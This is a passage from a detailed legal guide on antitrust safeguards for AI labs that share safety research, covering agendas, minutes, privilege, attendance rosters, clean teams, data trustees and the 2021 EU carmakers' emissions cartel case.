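| Any other business | Struck | Counsel cannot review a subject that nobody has named |

Agenda items on security can also raise antitrust problems. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). An agenda item called "accounts to block" would encourage the labs to agree on which customers to refuse, and a plaintiff could call that a group boycott. Counsel could change it to "technical signs of copying attempts" and leave each lab to decide alone how to treat its customers.

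### Leaving the agenda

The International Trademark Association (INTA) has one of the strictest agenda rules for its groups of trademark owners from the same industry. Its *Industry Group Competition Law Compliance Policy* requires a complete list of topics with no "any other business" item or equivalent, so a participant who thinks of something new has to wait for another meeting.

ETSI also limits discussion to the listed matters, but participants can amend the list at the meeting if they follow its formal decision procedure. The law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Safeguards to ensure antitrust compliance at trade association meetings* is less strict, advising members to stick to the agenda "unless there is a good reason to depart". A meeting template from LF Networking, a Linux Foundation project, includes "Agenda Bashing", engineers' slang for last-minute changes, and ends with "Any Other Topics".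 The foundation's policy tells participants to adhere to prepared agendas, but this template lets them raise almost any topic while doing so.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, relies mainly on open procedures to limit antitrust risk. Halpern and Daley (2024), in *Antitrust Guidelines for IETF Participants*, point to its fair and open participation, its appeals process and its rule that people take part as individuals, not as company representatives. They concede that others could still treat a participant's actions as the employer's. Openness makes a secret deal harder because customers and critics can follow the work. AI labs can't rely on openness to the same extent because publishing some of their findings would help attackers.

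The weakness of a "good reason" rule is that the people judging the reason are often the ones who want to have the conversation. INTA's rule avoids that problem but could delay a useful question by a month. ETSI's approach is probably the best model for labs, but every lab's counsel should also approve a new item before anyone discusses its substance. An item outside the scope statement also needs the slower approval that the statement requires.

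### The opening reminder

Many meetings open with an antitrust reminder. INTA provides a text for every meeting, while Murphy recommends a short statement at board meetings and wherever sensitive topics may come up. Hyperledger, a Linux Foundation blockchain project, starts every meeting with an on-screen notice instructing attendees to keep to the agenda. ETSI makes its chairs responsible for following the antitrust guidelines and expects a reminder at the start of each meeting, including joint meetings with the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

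An antitrust reminder can help a lab argue that a stray remark broke the rules and was not the purpose of the meeting. It can also hurt, because people who have just heard the rules cannot easily claim that they didn't know them. *2026-03-27 Meeting Notes* (2026), published by NeoNephos, a Linux Foundation open-source cloud project, includes such a reminder and an attendance section that names seventeen council members and five observers. One person appears under both headings, which is harmless there, but labs should record the role each person attended in.

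Standard antitrust reminders mostly cover commercial subjects. A model text in the book appendix *Association Antitrust Reminders and Meeting Guidelines* lists prices first. It usefully bans the listed subjects "whether seriously or in jest", since a joke about a launch date can still reveal the date. The Linux Foundation comes closer to what labs need by barring discussion of a company's plans for a product's design, characteristics or introduction date. ETSI's list of prohibited subjects includes "limitation of technical development or investment", which would cover a conversation about pausing AI development.

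A reminder for the three labs might read:

> Today's agenda covers released models only. Do not mention unreleased models, release dates, training methods, computing budgets, prices or customers, even as a joke or to explain a test result. If you cannot answer a question without doing so, leave it for your lawyer. These limits also apply in the chat, during breaks and after the meeting. Each lab decides alone how to use what it learns today.

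### Stopping a discussion

The chair's main antitrust duty is to stop an improper discussion. The Truckload Carriers Association tells chairs to halt discussion of impermissible subjects and to avoid making recommendations on legally doubtful ones. INTA requires every participant to interrupt and object. Labs should use both rules, because a chair who is following the science may miss a problem and a junior researcher may not want to interrupt a famous one.

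The chair should step in before anyone answers a sensitive question, because participants can't forget an answer once they have heard it, such as that a new model is due in March. If someone from Lab C asks why Lab A's scores improved so much, the chair can ask Lab A to consult its lawyer before replying. If Lab A has already answered, the chair should end the discussion without repeating the answer, and counsel should find out who heard it. A participant who objects or leaves should make sure the minutes record the objection or departure.

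ETSI expects its chairs to act independently of their employers' interests. That is harder in a group of three than in a large standards body, because a chair from one lab may benefit from a rival's careless answer. The labs could bring in an outside chair or someone from the Frontier Model Forum's staff, although the labs belong to the Forum.

Counsel can support the chair. McDonald Hopkins recommends having experienced antitrust lawyers, or at least staff with antitrust training, at trade association meetings. Amato (2021), in *A Reminder to Trade Associations to Tread Carefully*, recommends that in-house or outside counsel attend to monitor compliance. Foley & Lardner advises having lawyers monitor meetings where warranted, and notes that attending by video costs much less than attending in person.

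### Side meetings

The Truckload Carriers Association warns against secret or "rump" meetings held around official ones. INTA applies its limits on sensitive information to unofficial meetings, social events and written messages before, during and after a meeting. ETSI's rules also cover corridor talk and social gatherings. Under these rules, competitors may have dinner together but may not discuss the forbidden subjects there.

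AI researchers attend the same conferences and often used to work together, so a ban on all contact would be impossible to enforce. The labs can still require that project work happen only at scheduled meetings or in the project's own channels, so that nobody needs a private call to finish a discussion.

Video meetings make private conversations easier, so Foley & Lardner advises caution with chat and breakout rooms. It also suggests that presenters close unnecessary programs and turn off notifications before sharing a screen. File names, browser bookmarks and desktop images can reveal sensitive information, and in a lab, a folder named after an unannounced model might do so. Foley & Lardner also thinks larger meetings, especially ones that include customers, consultants or regulators, leave less opportunity for wrongdoing than small meetings of direct competitors.

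Some conversations will happen without minutes. For these, McDonald Hopkins suggests bringing a colleague and perhaps emailing the other participants a summary afterward. The email is useful if the conversation was proper. If someone disclosed a secret, the researcher should call a lawyer before writing the summary, because a careless one could spread the secret and create a damaging document.

### Complete or concise minutes

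INTA wants minutes to be a "complete and accurate record" of the meeting and requires participants to check that they reflect the actual discussion. Murphy wants them to reflect "generally what topics were discussed and any actions taken". ETSI, Foley & Lardner and McDonald Hopkins all ask for concise minutes. Foley & Lardner also asks for accuracy, and McDonald Hopkins for special attention to departures from the prepared material.

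These authorities agree about accuracy. The Linux Foundation tells participants to insist on accurate minutes, and the OpenInfra Foundation, another open-source organization, tells members to object when minutes get something wrong. They disagree about detail. A concise entry for the invented meeting might read:

> Item 2. Participants compared scores of released models on the shared tests. Lab B will rerun test 14.

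A fuller entry might read:

> Item 2. Lab B's score on test 14 was much lower than the others. Lab C asked whether Lab B had trained its model differently. Counsel for Lab B said that the scope statement excluded training methods, and nobody answered the question. The participants thought that a software error might explain the score. Lab B will rerun the test.

An investigator can get dates and names from either version and then interview the attendees. A plaintiff can compare the dates with what the companies did next. In *Carrier Corporation v. Outokumpu* (2012), a federal appeals court let a suit against copper tubing makers proceed. According to McDonald Hopkins, the court relied partly on allegations that the companies had coordinated through twice-yearly association meetings and that prices had risen around the same times. If two labs delay their models shortly after a meeting, the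 concise entry shows that they met but does little to help them explain what they discussed.

The fuller entry gives a better defense. It shows that someone asked an improper question, that counsel stopped it and that the group returned to the test. But a plaintiff could quote one sentence of it and leave out the next. If a participant reveals a lab's secret, very detailed minutes can also disclose it to everyone who receives a copy.

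Short minutes don't stop plaintiffs from looking elsewhere for evidence of an agreement. The law firm Venable (2002) draws a similar lesson about minutes and other official documents from a suit involving the International Air Transport Association. According to a passage from the record, some members had been absent for part of the agenda because their authorities barred them from such discussions. The plaintiffs still alleged that US airlines had helped plan the agenda, had known about a coming vote to lower commissions and had endorsed the lower rates. The court never ruled on the merits of those claims.

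Minutes should record the process fully and the technical content briefly. They should list every topic, decision and document, along with each departure from the agenda and each interruption. They do not need to repeat who said what about a test score if the approved slides already contain the score. When counsel stop an improper disclosure, the minutes should name its general subject and leave out the secret. The government sometimes requires more, including verbatim transcripts, for meetings it supervises.

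The secretary should circulate draft minutes while memories are fresh. ETG, an industry association, sends them to attendees before the next meeting. Counsel can review the draft, as Murphy suggests, but should correct errors without removing embarrassing facts. Accurate minutes of an awkward discussion are much easier to defend than minutes that a lawyer cleaned up. The labs also need to control automatic transcription tools, which can produce a full, unchecked record in addition to the approved minutes.

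A lab should also keep its own commercial response out of joint minutes. McDonald Hopkins advises a member that supports a measure for legitimate reasons of its own to record those reasons in both the minutes and its private records. But a lab should record its reasons for a release decision only in its private records. If Lab A delays a model after learning of a flaw, an internal memo from that week can show that it made the decision alone.

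### What legal privilege covers

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A researcher may refuse to disclose what she told her lawyer about a meeting, but a plaintiff can ask her under oath what a rival told her there.

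The privilege would normally cover Lab A's lawyer telling Lab A why an agenda item is risky, but not the agenda that all three labs receive or their joint minutes. Having a lawyer in the room, copying the lawyer on an email or marking a document "privileged" doesn't make a scientific discussion legal advice.

Sharing privileged legal advice with another lab's lawyers usually waives the privilege, but courts make an exception for parties that pursue a common legal interest. Courts disagree about the limits of this exception, and some require the parties to be facing or expecting litigation. A shared commercial interest is generally not enough. Counsel can reduce the risk of waiver by exchanging short instructions, such as "strike item 4", and keeping their reasons within their own labs.

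American rules also protect material that lawyers or their clients prepare because they expect litigation. Routine minutes don't qualify, since the labs would keep them anyway. Communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud aren't protected.

In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that legal professional privilege did not cover communications with in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. A lab that relies on an in-house lawyer to approve agendas should therefore assume that the Commission could read that lawyer's advice.

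### Records of research work

Joint research often happens between meetings. Researchers edit a shared document, submit code, comment on each other's changes and ask questions in chat. The minutes might record that "Lab B updated the test software" even though the update contained thousands of lines.

Much of this work can happen online. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, tells participants to link a Google account to their work email so that they can reach meetings and documents (*Get Involved*). Its NCRPA filings do not record that work or the documents members share. An August 2025 notice, for example, reported changes in the consortium's membership (Federal Register, 2025).

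Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also shared jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and have used these exchanges to develop datasets for evaluating models. The Forum credits its "legal and technical infrastructure" with ensuring antitrust compliance, but does not describe how it reviews material.

Shared systems can keep better records than a secretary. A code repository shows who changed each line and when, and a document's history can show earlier versions. These records can prove that a lab contributed only a test, but they can also preserve a secret that the lab deleted a minute later. For example, a researcher might upload a settings file that lists the models a program can test, including the internal name of an unreleased one. Every participant with access could then read the name, even though nobody said anything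 improper in a meeting.

Labs can review uploads the way they review agenda items, with someone at the contributing lab checking each file before uploading it. Routine files can follow a format that counsel have already approved. A project should have a workspace separate from the labs' product code, and the workspace should log who opened each file so that a lab can find out who saw material uploaded by mistake. Chat channels should have a named subject, and researchers should move substantial questions into a document that lawyers can review.

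Deleting everything quickly is risky. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats in litigation over its app store. Many chats disappeared after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting. When Epic Games' case went to trial that year, the judge allowed the jury to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google. The Justice Department and the FTC announced in January 2024 that they would update their standard demands to address collaboration tools and disappearing messages. Labs can set ordinary retention periods for joint chats, but must suspend deletion when they reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation.

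### What lawyers may not recognize

Agenda review works best when counsel can recognize a dangerous subject, but most antitrust training concerns commercial conversations. Amato lists "watch words" that should put a listener on guard, including complaints that a competitor is "going rogue" and that deal terms are ruining someone. Some would help at a lab meeting, such as "We haven't published these numbers, but…" and any talk of a member's future plans, but none concerns model training. The IETF's topics to avoid are also commercial: prices and profit margins, vendors' relationships with customers, supply chains, market opportunities and pay.

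The lawyer at the meeting may not be an antitrust specialist. According to *An Antitrust Primer for Attending Trade Association Meetings and Assessing Antitrust Compliance*, associations often ask lawyers from other fields to handle compliance. Such a lawyer might have to learn antitrust law and machine learning at the same time.

These invented remarks could pass for ordinary scientific discussion:

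| Remark | What a lawyer may hear | What a rival may learn |
|---|---|---|
| "The August checkpoint still fails this test." | A test result | A new model was already in training in August, since a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training |
| "The safeguards held once we moved the safety data earlier." | A safety method | A training recipe that may have taken many failed experiments to find |
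| "The full document only fits in the new model." | A practical problem with the test | The next model accepts longer inputs |
| "We can't run this until the cluster frees up in May." | Scheduling | A large training run may end in May |

Counsel need to know what a technical fact reveals and how a competitor could use it, because the antitrust risk varies. A rival that learns a training recipe may build a better product and compete harder, so the main loss to the lab that shared it may be a trade secret. Knowing when a training run ends lets a rival predict a release, which is a clearer antitrust problem. Technical exchange can still reduce competition, especially if labs come to expect that they will share every advance and stop trying to get ahead.

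Research restrictions can cause antitrust trouble even when nobody discusses prices. The Antitrust Counselor (2019) describes an FTC settlement with the animal breeders' association NAAB, whose rules limited how members could use technology and information from research that involved NAAB. The settlement required NAAB to end those limits. A lawyer at a lab meeting should therefore be as alert to a proposal that nobody use a method commercially as to talk about prices.

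Competitors can also use a safety topic to hide a limit on supply, or appear to. Grocers and food manufacturers accused egg producers of using animal health guidelines to conceal a plan to reduce the egg supply, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell. A plaintiff could make a similar claim about a shared AI safety test if passing it took months and every lab agreed to wait. An agenda that lists only "testing standards" would not settle whether the claim was true. Some agendas have been deliberately false, as in the lysine cartel.

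Lawyers who don't know AI can misread agenda items. "Output" in AI usually means the text or code that a model produces, but in antitrust law, agreements to limit output are a classic offense. Counsel might therefore strike a harmless item called "restricting harmful outputs" and approve a riskier one called "checkpoint results".

### Technical advisers and approved slides

The most direct remedy is to give counsel a technical adviser. A researcher from Lab A knows which of Lab A's facts are secret and can check material before the lab shares it. But if that person also listens to Lab B's answers, Lab A may later have trouble showing that it didn't use them. An outside expert avoids that problem but may miss a clue about an unreleased model. Each lab could have an employee review its outgoing material, and an independent expert could help the chair during the meeting.

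Approving slides before the meeting makes review easier. McDonald Hopkins recommends preparing presentations as well as agendas in advance, and a technical adviser can check a chart more carefully on paper than during thirty seconds on a screen. Researchers may be most likely to improvise during the questions that follow, which approved slides don't cover. Participants can submit technical questions beforehand and answer unexpected ones in writing after review. This will make the discussion slower and less useful, since researchers often find the important question by arguing about an answer.

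Using a standard form for results saves review time. The labs could agree that every result will include the name of a released model, its public release date, the test version and the score. Counsel and the technical advisers would review the form once, and after that only changes to it. A standard form works better for repeated tests than for attempts to explain a strange result.

If three labs each take five working days to review an agenda, approval takes three weeks when they review it one after another. It takes one week when they review it at the same time, or longer if one lab makes a change that the others have to check. The Frontier Model Forum took twenty months to set up its exchange of safety information, from receiving the mandate in July 2023 to its members signing the agreement in March 2025. Antitrust was probably only one reason it took so long, since the members also had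 to protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

A three-week delay may not matter for a yearly comparison of test methods. Labs can keep full review for new research topics and use standard forms for routine results. Urgent warnings, such as those about a jailbreak criminals are already using, can go through the lawyer on call, and the sender should record what it sent and why it could not wait.

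## Who may attend: research staff and product staff

Attendance limits provide a second safeguard because a lawyer reviewing an agenda may not notice that a remark about a checkpoint reveals a launch date. A protocol names who may take part and keeps commercial staff out, since information does less harm if the people who set prices, output and launch plans never receive it. This is hard for AI labs because the researchers who understand a safety problem may also be building the next model.

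### Why it matters who listens

Attendance limits are meant to restrict meetings to people who cannot use a rival's commercial secrets. Suppose a researcher at Lab A learns that Lab B will not release its next model before May. This harms customers if somebody at Lab A acts on it, perhaps by delaying a price cut until then, but not if the researcher has no say over prices and tells nobody who does.

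The limits also help a lab defend itself. EU courts presume that a company that coordinates with its rivals uses what it learned from them for as long as it stays in the market, and the company has to prove otherwise. A lab could point to records showing that nobody who plans its launches received the information. Silence doesn't protect a listener. Under the EU's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company generally counts as accepting sensitive information unless it publicly distances itself or reports the disclosure, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*

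The US agencies reasoned similarly in their guidelines of 2000, since withdrawn. They suggested that companies in a research collaboration might keep marketing staff off it, and that companies marketing products together could show sensitive information only to certain people or to an independent third party. Excluding marketing staff from joint research makes sense when engineers know little about launches, but it helps less at a lab whose engineers know the launch date because they have to finish the model by then.

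### A named roster and a role test

Each lab should first list the people who may attend, with their jobs, managers and other projects. Counsel for every lab approve the list, and the chair admits nobody else. The list needs more than job titles because "research scientist" can describe both a person who writes hacking tests and a person who decides what goes into the next training run. If someone reveals a secret, the list also shows who may have heard it.

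Labs may not know how many joint groups their employees already belong to. The Antitrust Compliance Handbook's *Participation in Trade Associations and Political Activities* recommends sending each department a questionnaire and searching the company's payments for words such as "dues". It advises companies to stay out of associations that lack minimum safeguards and to train every employee who takes part in any associations they join. Payment records would miss many research groups, because researchers can join a shared chat channel or an open-source testing project for free. Labs should also ask managers about shared documents and code repositories.

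Counsel then check what each person on the list decides or helps to decide:

- Does the person set or recommend prices, sales targets or release dates?
- Does the person choose how a commercial model is trained, or how much computing power it gets?
- Does the person write plans or forecasts for people who make those decisions?

A rule against marketing staff would exclude only some of the people covered by the first question. The other questions cover research managers and analysts, who may have more influence over the next model than anyone in sales. Counsel should repeat the check whenever a participant changes jobs, and every few months regardless, because duties in a growing company can change without a new title.

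### Clean teams

A clean team is a small, named group that may see a rival's sensitive information and stays out of commercial decisions. The practice comes from mergers, where a buyer needs to study the other company's contracts and prices to decide what that company is worth. The two remain competitors until the deal closes, and the deal may fail. A clean team can read the details and give the buyer's management a summary without the sensitive parts. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* traces the practice to merger cases such as Altice/PT Portugal. The European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million in 2018, partly because it had received PT Portugal's sensitive information before the Commission cleared the takeover.

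The EU's 2023 guidelines extended the idea of clean teams to other dealings between rivals. Bird & Bird's examples are production agreements, bidding consortia and purchasing alliances. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* describes a new section on limiting who can see sensitive information and how they can use it. The guidelines describe clean team members as people outside a company's commercial operations who work under strict confidentiality rules. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) welcomed the advice but found it too brief, and regretted an apparent restriction on who may join a team.

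A clean team could let labs share a warning that the narrow scope clause would forbid. Suppose Lab B finds that an unreleased model will steal passwords when it controls a web browser. Lab B's clean team describes the failure to Lab A's clean team, which works out whether Lab A's models could have the same weakness. Lab A's developers receive only an instruction to run a specific test on every model that can use a browser. They may guess that a rival has found a problem, but they don't learn which rival or how capable its model is. Counsel should check the instruction before it leaves the team, because it could accidentally reveal confidential information.

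Members can sign a written undertaking. One for this project might read:

> I will use restricted information from the other labs only for this project, and I will discuss it only with the clean teams and antitrust counsel. I do not decide or advise on prices, release dates, training budgets or the design of commercial models. I will not start such work at my lab until six months after I last received restricted information, unless counsel confirm in writing that the information is public or out of date. I will tell counsel before I change jobs. Nothing in this undertaking stops me from reporting a possible violation of the law to the authorities.

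A signed promise makes the rules clear and gives a lab grounds to discipline someone who breaks them, but the lab is still responsible for what its employees do. The last sentence of the promise is there so that signing it doesn't discourage people from reporting collusion.

The waiting period before a researcher returns to commercial work should last about as long as the information stays useful. A release date loses most of its value when the model comes out, while a training method may remain valuable for years. Six months is a compromise, but it is a long time to stay away from commercial models, and some of the best people would refuse to join. Research consortia have often depended on people taking what they learned back to their employers. SEMATECH, which US chipmakers founded in 1987 to improve their manufacturing, borrowed many of its technical staff from member companies, and keeping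 every returning engineer away from commercial work would have defeated much of its purpose. A waiting period is easier to justify for the few people who see restricted information than for all participants.

### Pooling data through a third party

When labs need only a combined figure, their staff don't have to see each other's data. Steptoe's *Key guidelines in light of the new EU Horizontal Guidelines* explains that companies cooperating on regulation commonly appoint an independent information trustee. The trustee collects each company's data under a non-disclosure agreement, verifies it and combines it into one data set. The law firm Mills & Reeve says each participant should be able to see only its own information and the final combined result.

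If three labs wanted to know how often their safeguards fail against the same set of jailbreaks, they could proceed as follows:

1. Counsel agree on the question, the definitions and the form of the answer before anyone sends data.
2. Each lab sends its figures to the trustee and to nobody else.
3. The trustee checks that the labs measured the same thing and asks about odd results privately.
4. The trustee combines the figures and removes names, dates and descriptions of models.
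5. The trustee checks whether any lab could work out another's figure, and makes the result less precise if so.
6. Every lab receives the same result at the same time.

The fifth step is difficult when there are few participants. Suppose three labs have failure rates of 2%, 4% and 9%, which average 5%. The lab with the 2% rate can multiply the average by three and subtract its own rate to learn that the other two add up to 13%. If it can estimate one of them by testing a public model, it can estimate the other too. With only two labs, each can calculate the other's rate exactly from the average.

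US agencies once set numerical limits for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to draw on at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew those limits in 2023, but they are still a useful comparison. Three labs would be too few to meet them. The six Frontier Model Forum members that Felstead lists would be enough, but one large developer could still supply more than a quarter of a figure weighted by the number of users.

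Pooling also removes much of the detail safety researchers want. A lab can learn from an average failure rate of 5% that its own safeguards are unusually weak, but not what the best lab did differently. A description of a particular failure would be more useful, but it might also identify the model. The trustee also should not recommend a common response, since labs can form an agreement through a third party.

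### The carmakers' technical meetings

Technical meetings can lead to collusion, although rosters and clean teams are often designed on the assumption that commercial staff are the main danger. In July 2021 the European Commission found that five German car companies had colluded at technical meetings, in a case that did not concern prices.

The companies were Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche, the last three all part of the Volkswagen group. Their representatives met regularly in what they called the "circle of five" to discuss cars and components, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. One subject was selective catalytic reduction, which removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. The car carries AdBlue in a separate tank that has to be refilled.

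Tank size, refill distance and exhaust cleaning depend on one another. A car with a 10-litre tank that uses one litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres can travel 10,000 kilometres between refills. If the manufacturer uses more AdBlue to clean the exhaust better, the driver has to refill sooner or the car needs a larger tank. Larger tanks take up space and add weight, which increases fuel consumption. Each company could have found its own balance and competed on the result.

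On June 25, 2009, the companies instead agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe with a range of 10,000 kilometers. For most manufacturers this meant 8 to 10 litres, assuming a car used 0.8 to 1.0 litre per 1,000 kilometers, according to *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish edition of the European Commission's official summary. In 2011 the companies confirmed that they still wanted to move to smaller tanks. They also exchanged the tank sizes, ranges and expected AdBlue consumption of different models. They knew that more AdBlue would clean the exhaust better than the law required in some driving conditions, and they signaled to each other that they would not aim to exceed the legal standard.

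The infringement ended on October 1, 2014, when the companies confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank size. Their tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed. BMW argued that the talks had not affected its products. According to Rebstock, in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW built two tanks into most of its vehicles, and the talks were meant to encourage oil companies to install AdBlue pumps. BMW also said the discussions were not secret, because the oil industry and two car industry associations knew their aims. In the settlement, however, it accepted that the exchange had created "excessive transparency" about tanks, ranges and consumption.

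Those arguments did not clear the companies. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission treated the conduct as a restriction "by object", meaning harmful by its nature, so it did not have to prove that the companies carried out the plan. The companies also claimed they had organized the meetings to avoid competition problems. The Commission replied that carmakers advertise their environmental performance, and that internal documents showed the companies thought customers cared about refills, according to Portolano Cavallo.

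The European Commission said the case concerned only technical coordination, not prices, costs or quantities, and its summary does not mention sales staff. Excluding sales staff would not have prevented the collusion, because the people in the room could restrict competition by discussing how well the product would work.

The fines totaled €875,189,000. The Commission started with 16% of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars that used the technology and multiplied that by the 5.27 years the infringement lasted. It added 16% of sales as a deterrent. Every company received a 20% reduction because the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, and another 10% for settling. By this formula, BMW's fine was about 72% of its relevant sales for one year.

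| Company | Reduction for helping the investigation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 100%, for reporting the cartel first | None |
| Volkswagen group | 45% | €502,362,000 |
| BMW | None | €372,827,000 |

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to EACCNY's *Antitrust*, which reprints the Commission's press release. The Commission had also investigated talks about particle filters for petrol engines, but dropped that inquiry for lack of evidence.

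### What the Commission left alone

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter about other parts of their cooperation. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) lists eight areas that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal Commission decision. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for AI labs.

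| What the carmakers did together | Why officials did not pursue it | Similar work for labs |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software for controlling the AdBlue dose | Each company set it up for its own cars | Testing software that each lab sets up itself |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each company could develop and sell other technology | Joint work on one safety method, with no limit on others |
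| Standardized the opening for refilling the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | A common format for test questions |
| Wrote specifications for certain parts | They set a minimum, and any company could ask for more | A minimum standard for outside testers |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | One product could serve every car | Quality standards for test data that labs buy |
| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Warnings did not seem to affect which car people bought, and common ones could help drivers who changed cars | Common warnings about risky uses |
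| Discussed a network of places to refill | The cars needed one, and officials approved if the companies shared data on expected demand only in anonymized, combined form | Pooled estimates of the need for outside testers |
| Prepared a common position on emissions laws | They could try to influence laws but not coordinate their conduct in the market | Joint comments on proposed AI rules |

Whether the carmakers could safely discuss something depended on the subject, not on who attended. They could discuss the shape of a filler opening, but not how much AdBlue their cars would use. Several approvals also depended on each company's freedom to do better or choose something else. Talks about refill stations could easily move from an approved subject to a forbidden one, because fuel companies planning a network need to know how much AdBlue drivers will buy, which depends on how much each manufacturer's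 cars consume. The carmakers could have sent their forecasts to a trustee and published only the total.

AI labs could have a similar conversation about safety tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Suppose researchers at three labs decide that two weeks of testing will satisfy the law, and each tells the others that its lab doesn't plan to do more. Although nobody has mentioned prices or release dates, and all of them may sincerely care about safety, they have removed much of the pressure on each lab to test more thoroughly than its rivals, much as the carmakers did with emissions. A protocol should therefore let labs compare how tests work but forbid any understanding about how little testing is enough.

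### Researchers who also build products

At an AI lab, research staff may know more valuable secrets than sales staff. A researcher may know which training methods failed, how a new one works and what an unreleased model can do, while a salesperson may know next month's price, which will soon be public. Excluding sales staff from meetings protects the price but does little to protect research secrets.

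Safety research can also turn into product research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI systems with human judgments of their behavior. They wanted a better way to tell systems what people want, which was a safety problem. OpenAI later used the same approach to train the models behind ChatGPT. Anyone could use the published method. If two labs privately exchanged a similar method today, they could gain an advantage over everyone else, and a product team would have good reason to want that method.

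The same people may work on safety and on product quality because the two are hard to separate. For example, a researcher who trains a model to refuse requests for hacking help must also keep it from refusing harmless programming questions, because customers will leave if it refuses too often. That researcher understands safeguards better than almost anyone else and may have the most to contribute to a joint project, but would fail a strict role test.

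Some projects make it hard to separate research staff from product staff. Felstead suggests that labs could jointly create models for safety evaluation. Their researchers would have to decide together how to train a model, so each lab would learn how the other approaches training. A lab could keep those researchers away from its commercial models during the project. A large company might manage that, but a small lab with one training team could not.

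When the same person trains and tests models, a lab can realistically either send someone who only designs and runs tests, or send the person who trains models and restrict the discussion to released models and shared tests. The first option protects more secrets but may leave the group without the expertise it needs. The second is better for most technical work, but it depends on that person remembering which facts are public.

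### People who change employers

An undertaking controls only the work a person does for the lab that enforces it. AI researchers often leave for competitors, which offer large sums to hire them. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind and later worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic.

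California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A former employee must still protect the old lab's trade secrets, but she cannot forget which experiments failed. She may avoid repeating them at her new job without telling anyone why. Neither lab could easily tell whether she was using a secret or ordinary research judgment.

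If labs promised not to hire each other's project staff, they would create a new antitrust problem, since companies also compete for workers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach each other's employees. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a related suit by workers. A narrow restriction that a real joint project needs might be lawful under the rule of reason, but a general promise not to hire could be illegal per se. The waiting period should therefore limit only the jobs a person takes within the same lab.

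When someone leaves, a lab can still close her project accounts the same day and remind her in writing of what she agreed to keep secret. If she joins another lab in the project, counsel there should keep her off the clean team for any subject on which she holds her former employer's secrets. These steps protect documents and help show good faith, but they cannot control what she remembers.

### AI note-takers and research agents

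Software can also carry information out of a meeting. According to Simmons & Simmons, the EU guidelines already count input into a shared algorithmic tool as a way for a company to disclose sensitive information. The risks described here for note-taking software and research agents are inferred from how such software works, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

An attendance limit can fail without anyone meaning to pass on information. For example, a researcher might bring an AI note-taker to a project meeting, and it saves a transcript in the lab's general document system. If a product manager who was never on the roster later asks the company's AI assistant when rivals are likely to release new models, the assistant could find the transcript and answer from it.

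A research agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, could cause a similar problem. It might study another lab's test code in the morning and use its notes from that task to work on a commercial model in the afternoon. If the lab later trains a model on the agent's records, removing the information could be very difficult. A lab should list agents on the roster, as it does people, and give each one an account limited to the project. The lab should also turn off any memory shared with other work and keep project records out of training data.

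A lab can delete everything an agent learned when the project ends, which it can't do with a human participant, as long as it keeps the agent's records separate and doesn't train on them. The lab would have to prove the deletion, which requires detailed logs of what the agent read and where it stored its notes.

### Sorting by subject or by decision-making power

The car emissions case gives labs a reason to restrict meetings more by subject than by job title, because the companies broke the law on some technical matters and acted lawfully on others. Mondaq's distinction between threat reports and release plans is also based on subject. A subject rule also applies to everyone in the room, including the most senior scientist.

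Rules about what attendees may discuss work only if they notice when they reach a forbidden subject, and a researcher can reveal an unreleased model while discussing a permitted test. Excluding people who decide prices or launches reduces the harm when that happens, since the listeners cannot change either. But formal power is an imperfect guide, because a junior researcher with no authority may still persuade a manager to copy a rival's method.

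Labs can combine the two. Everyone on the roster follows the same subject rules, and counsel use the role test to decide who may hear more:

| Person | Shared tests of released models | Restricted facts about unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Test designer with no part in commercial models | May attend | Clean team |
| Researcher training the next model | May attend | No access |
| Research manager who approves training runs | Receives approved reports | Receives only the clean team's instructions |
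| Product manager or salesperson | Receives approved reports | No access |
| Antitrust counsel | May attend | Access as needed for review |
| AI agent | Project account only | Separate clean team account |

The hardest decision is whether research managers may attend. A warning about an unreleased model is useful only if someone can delay a release because of it, but the clean team is supposed to keep such people uninformed. The team can tell the manager to run a specific test before launch without saying which rival found the problem. If the manager's model fails, the lab has its own evidence for a delay. If it passes, the manager may reasonably ask why the test was worth two weeks, and the team cannot fully explain. A lab should establish before the first meeting whether its managers will trust such instructions.

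## Objecting, leaving and withdrawing

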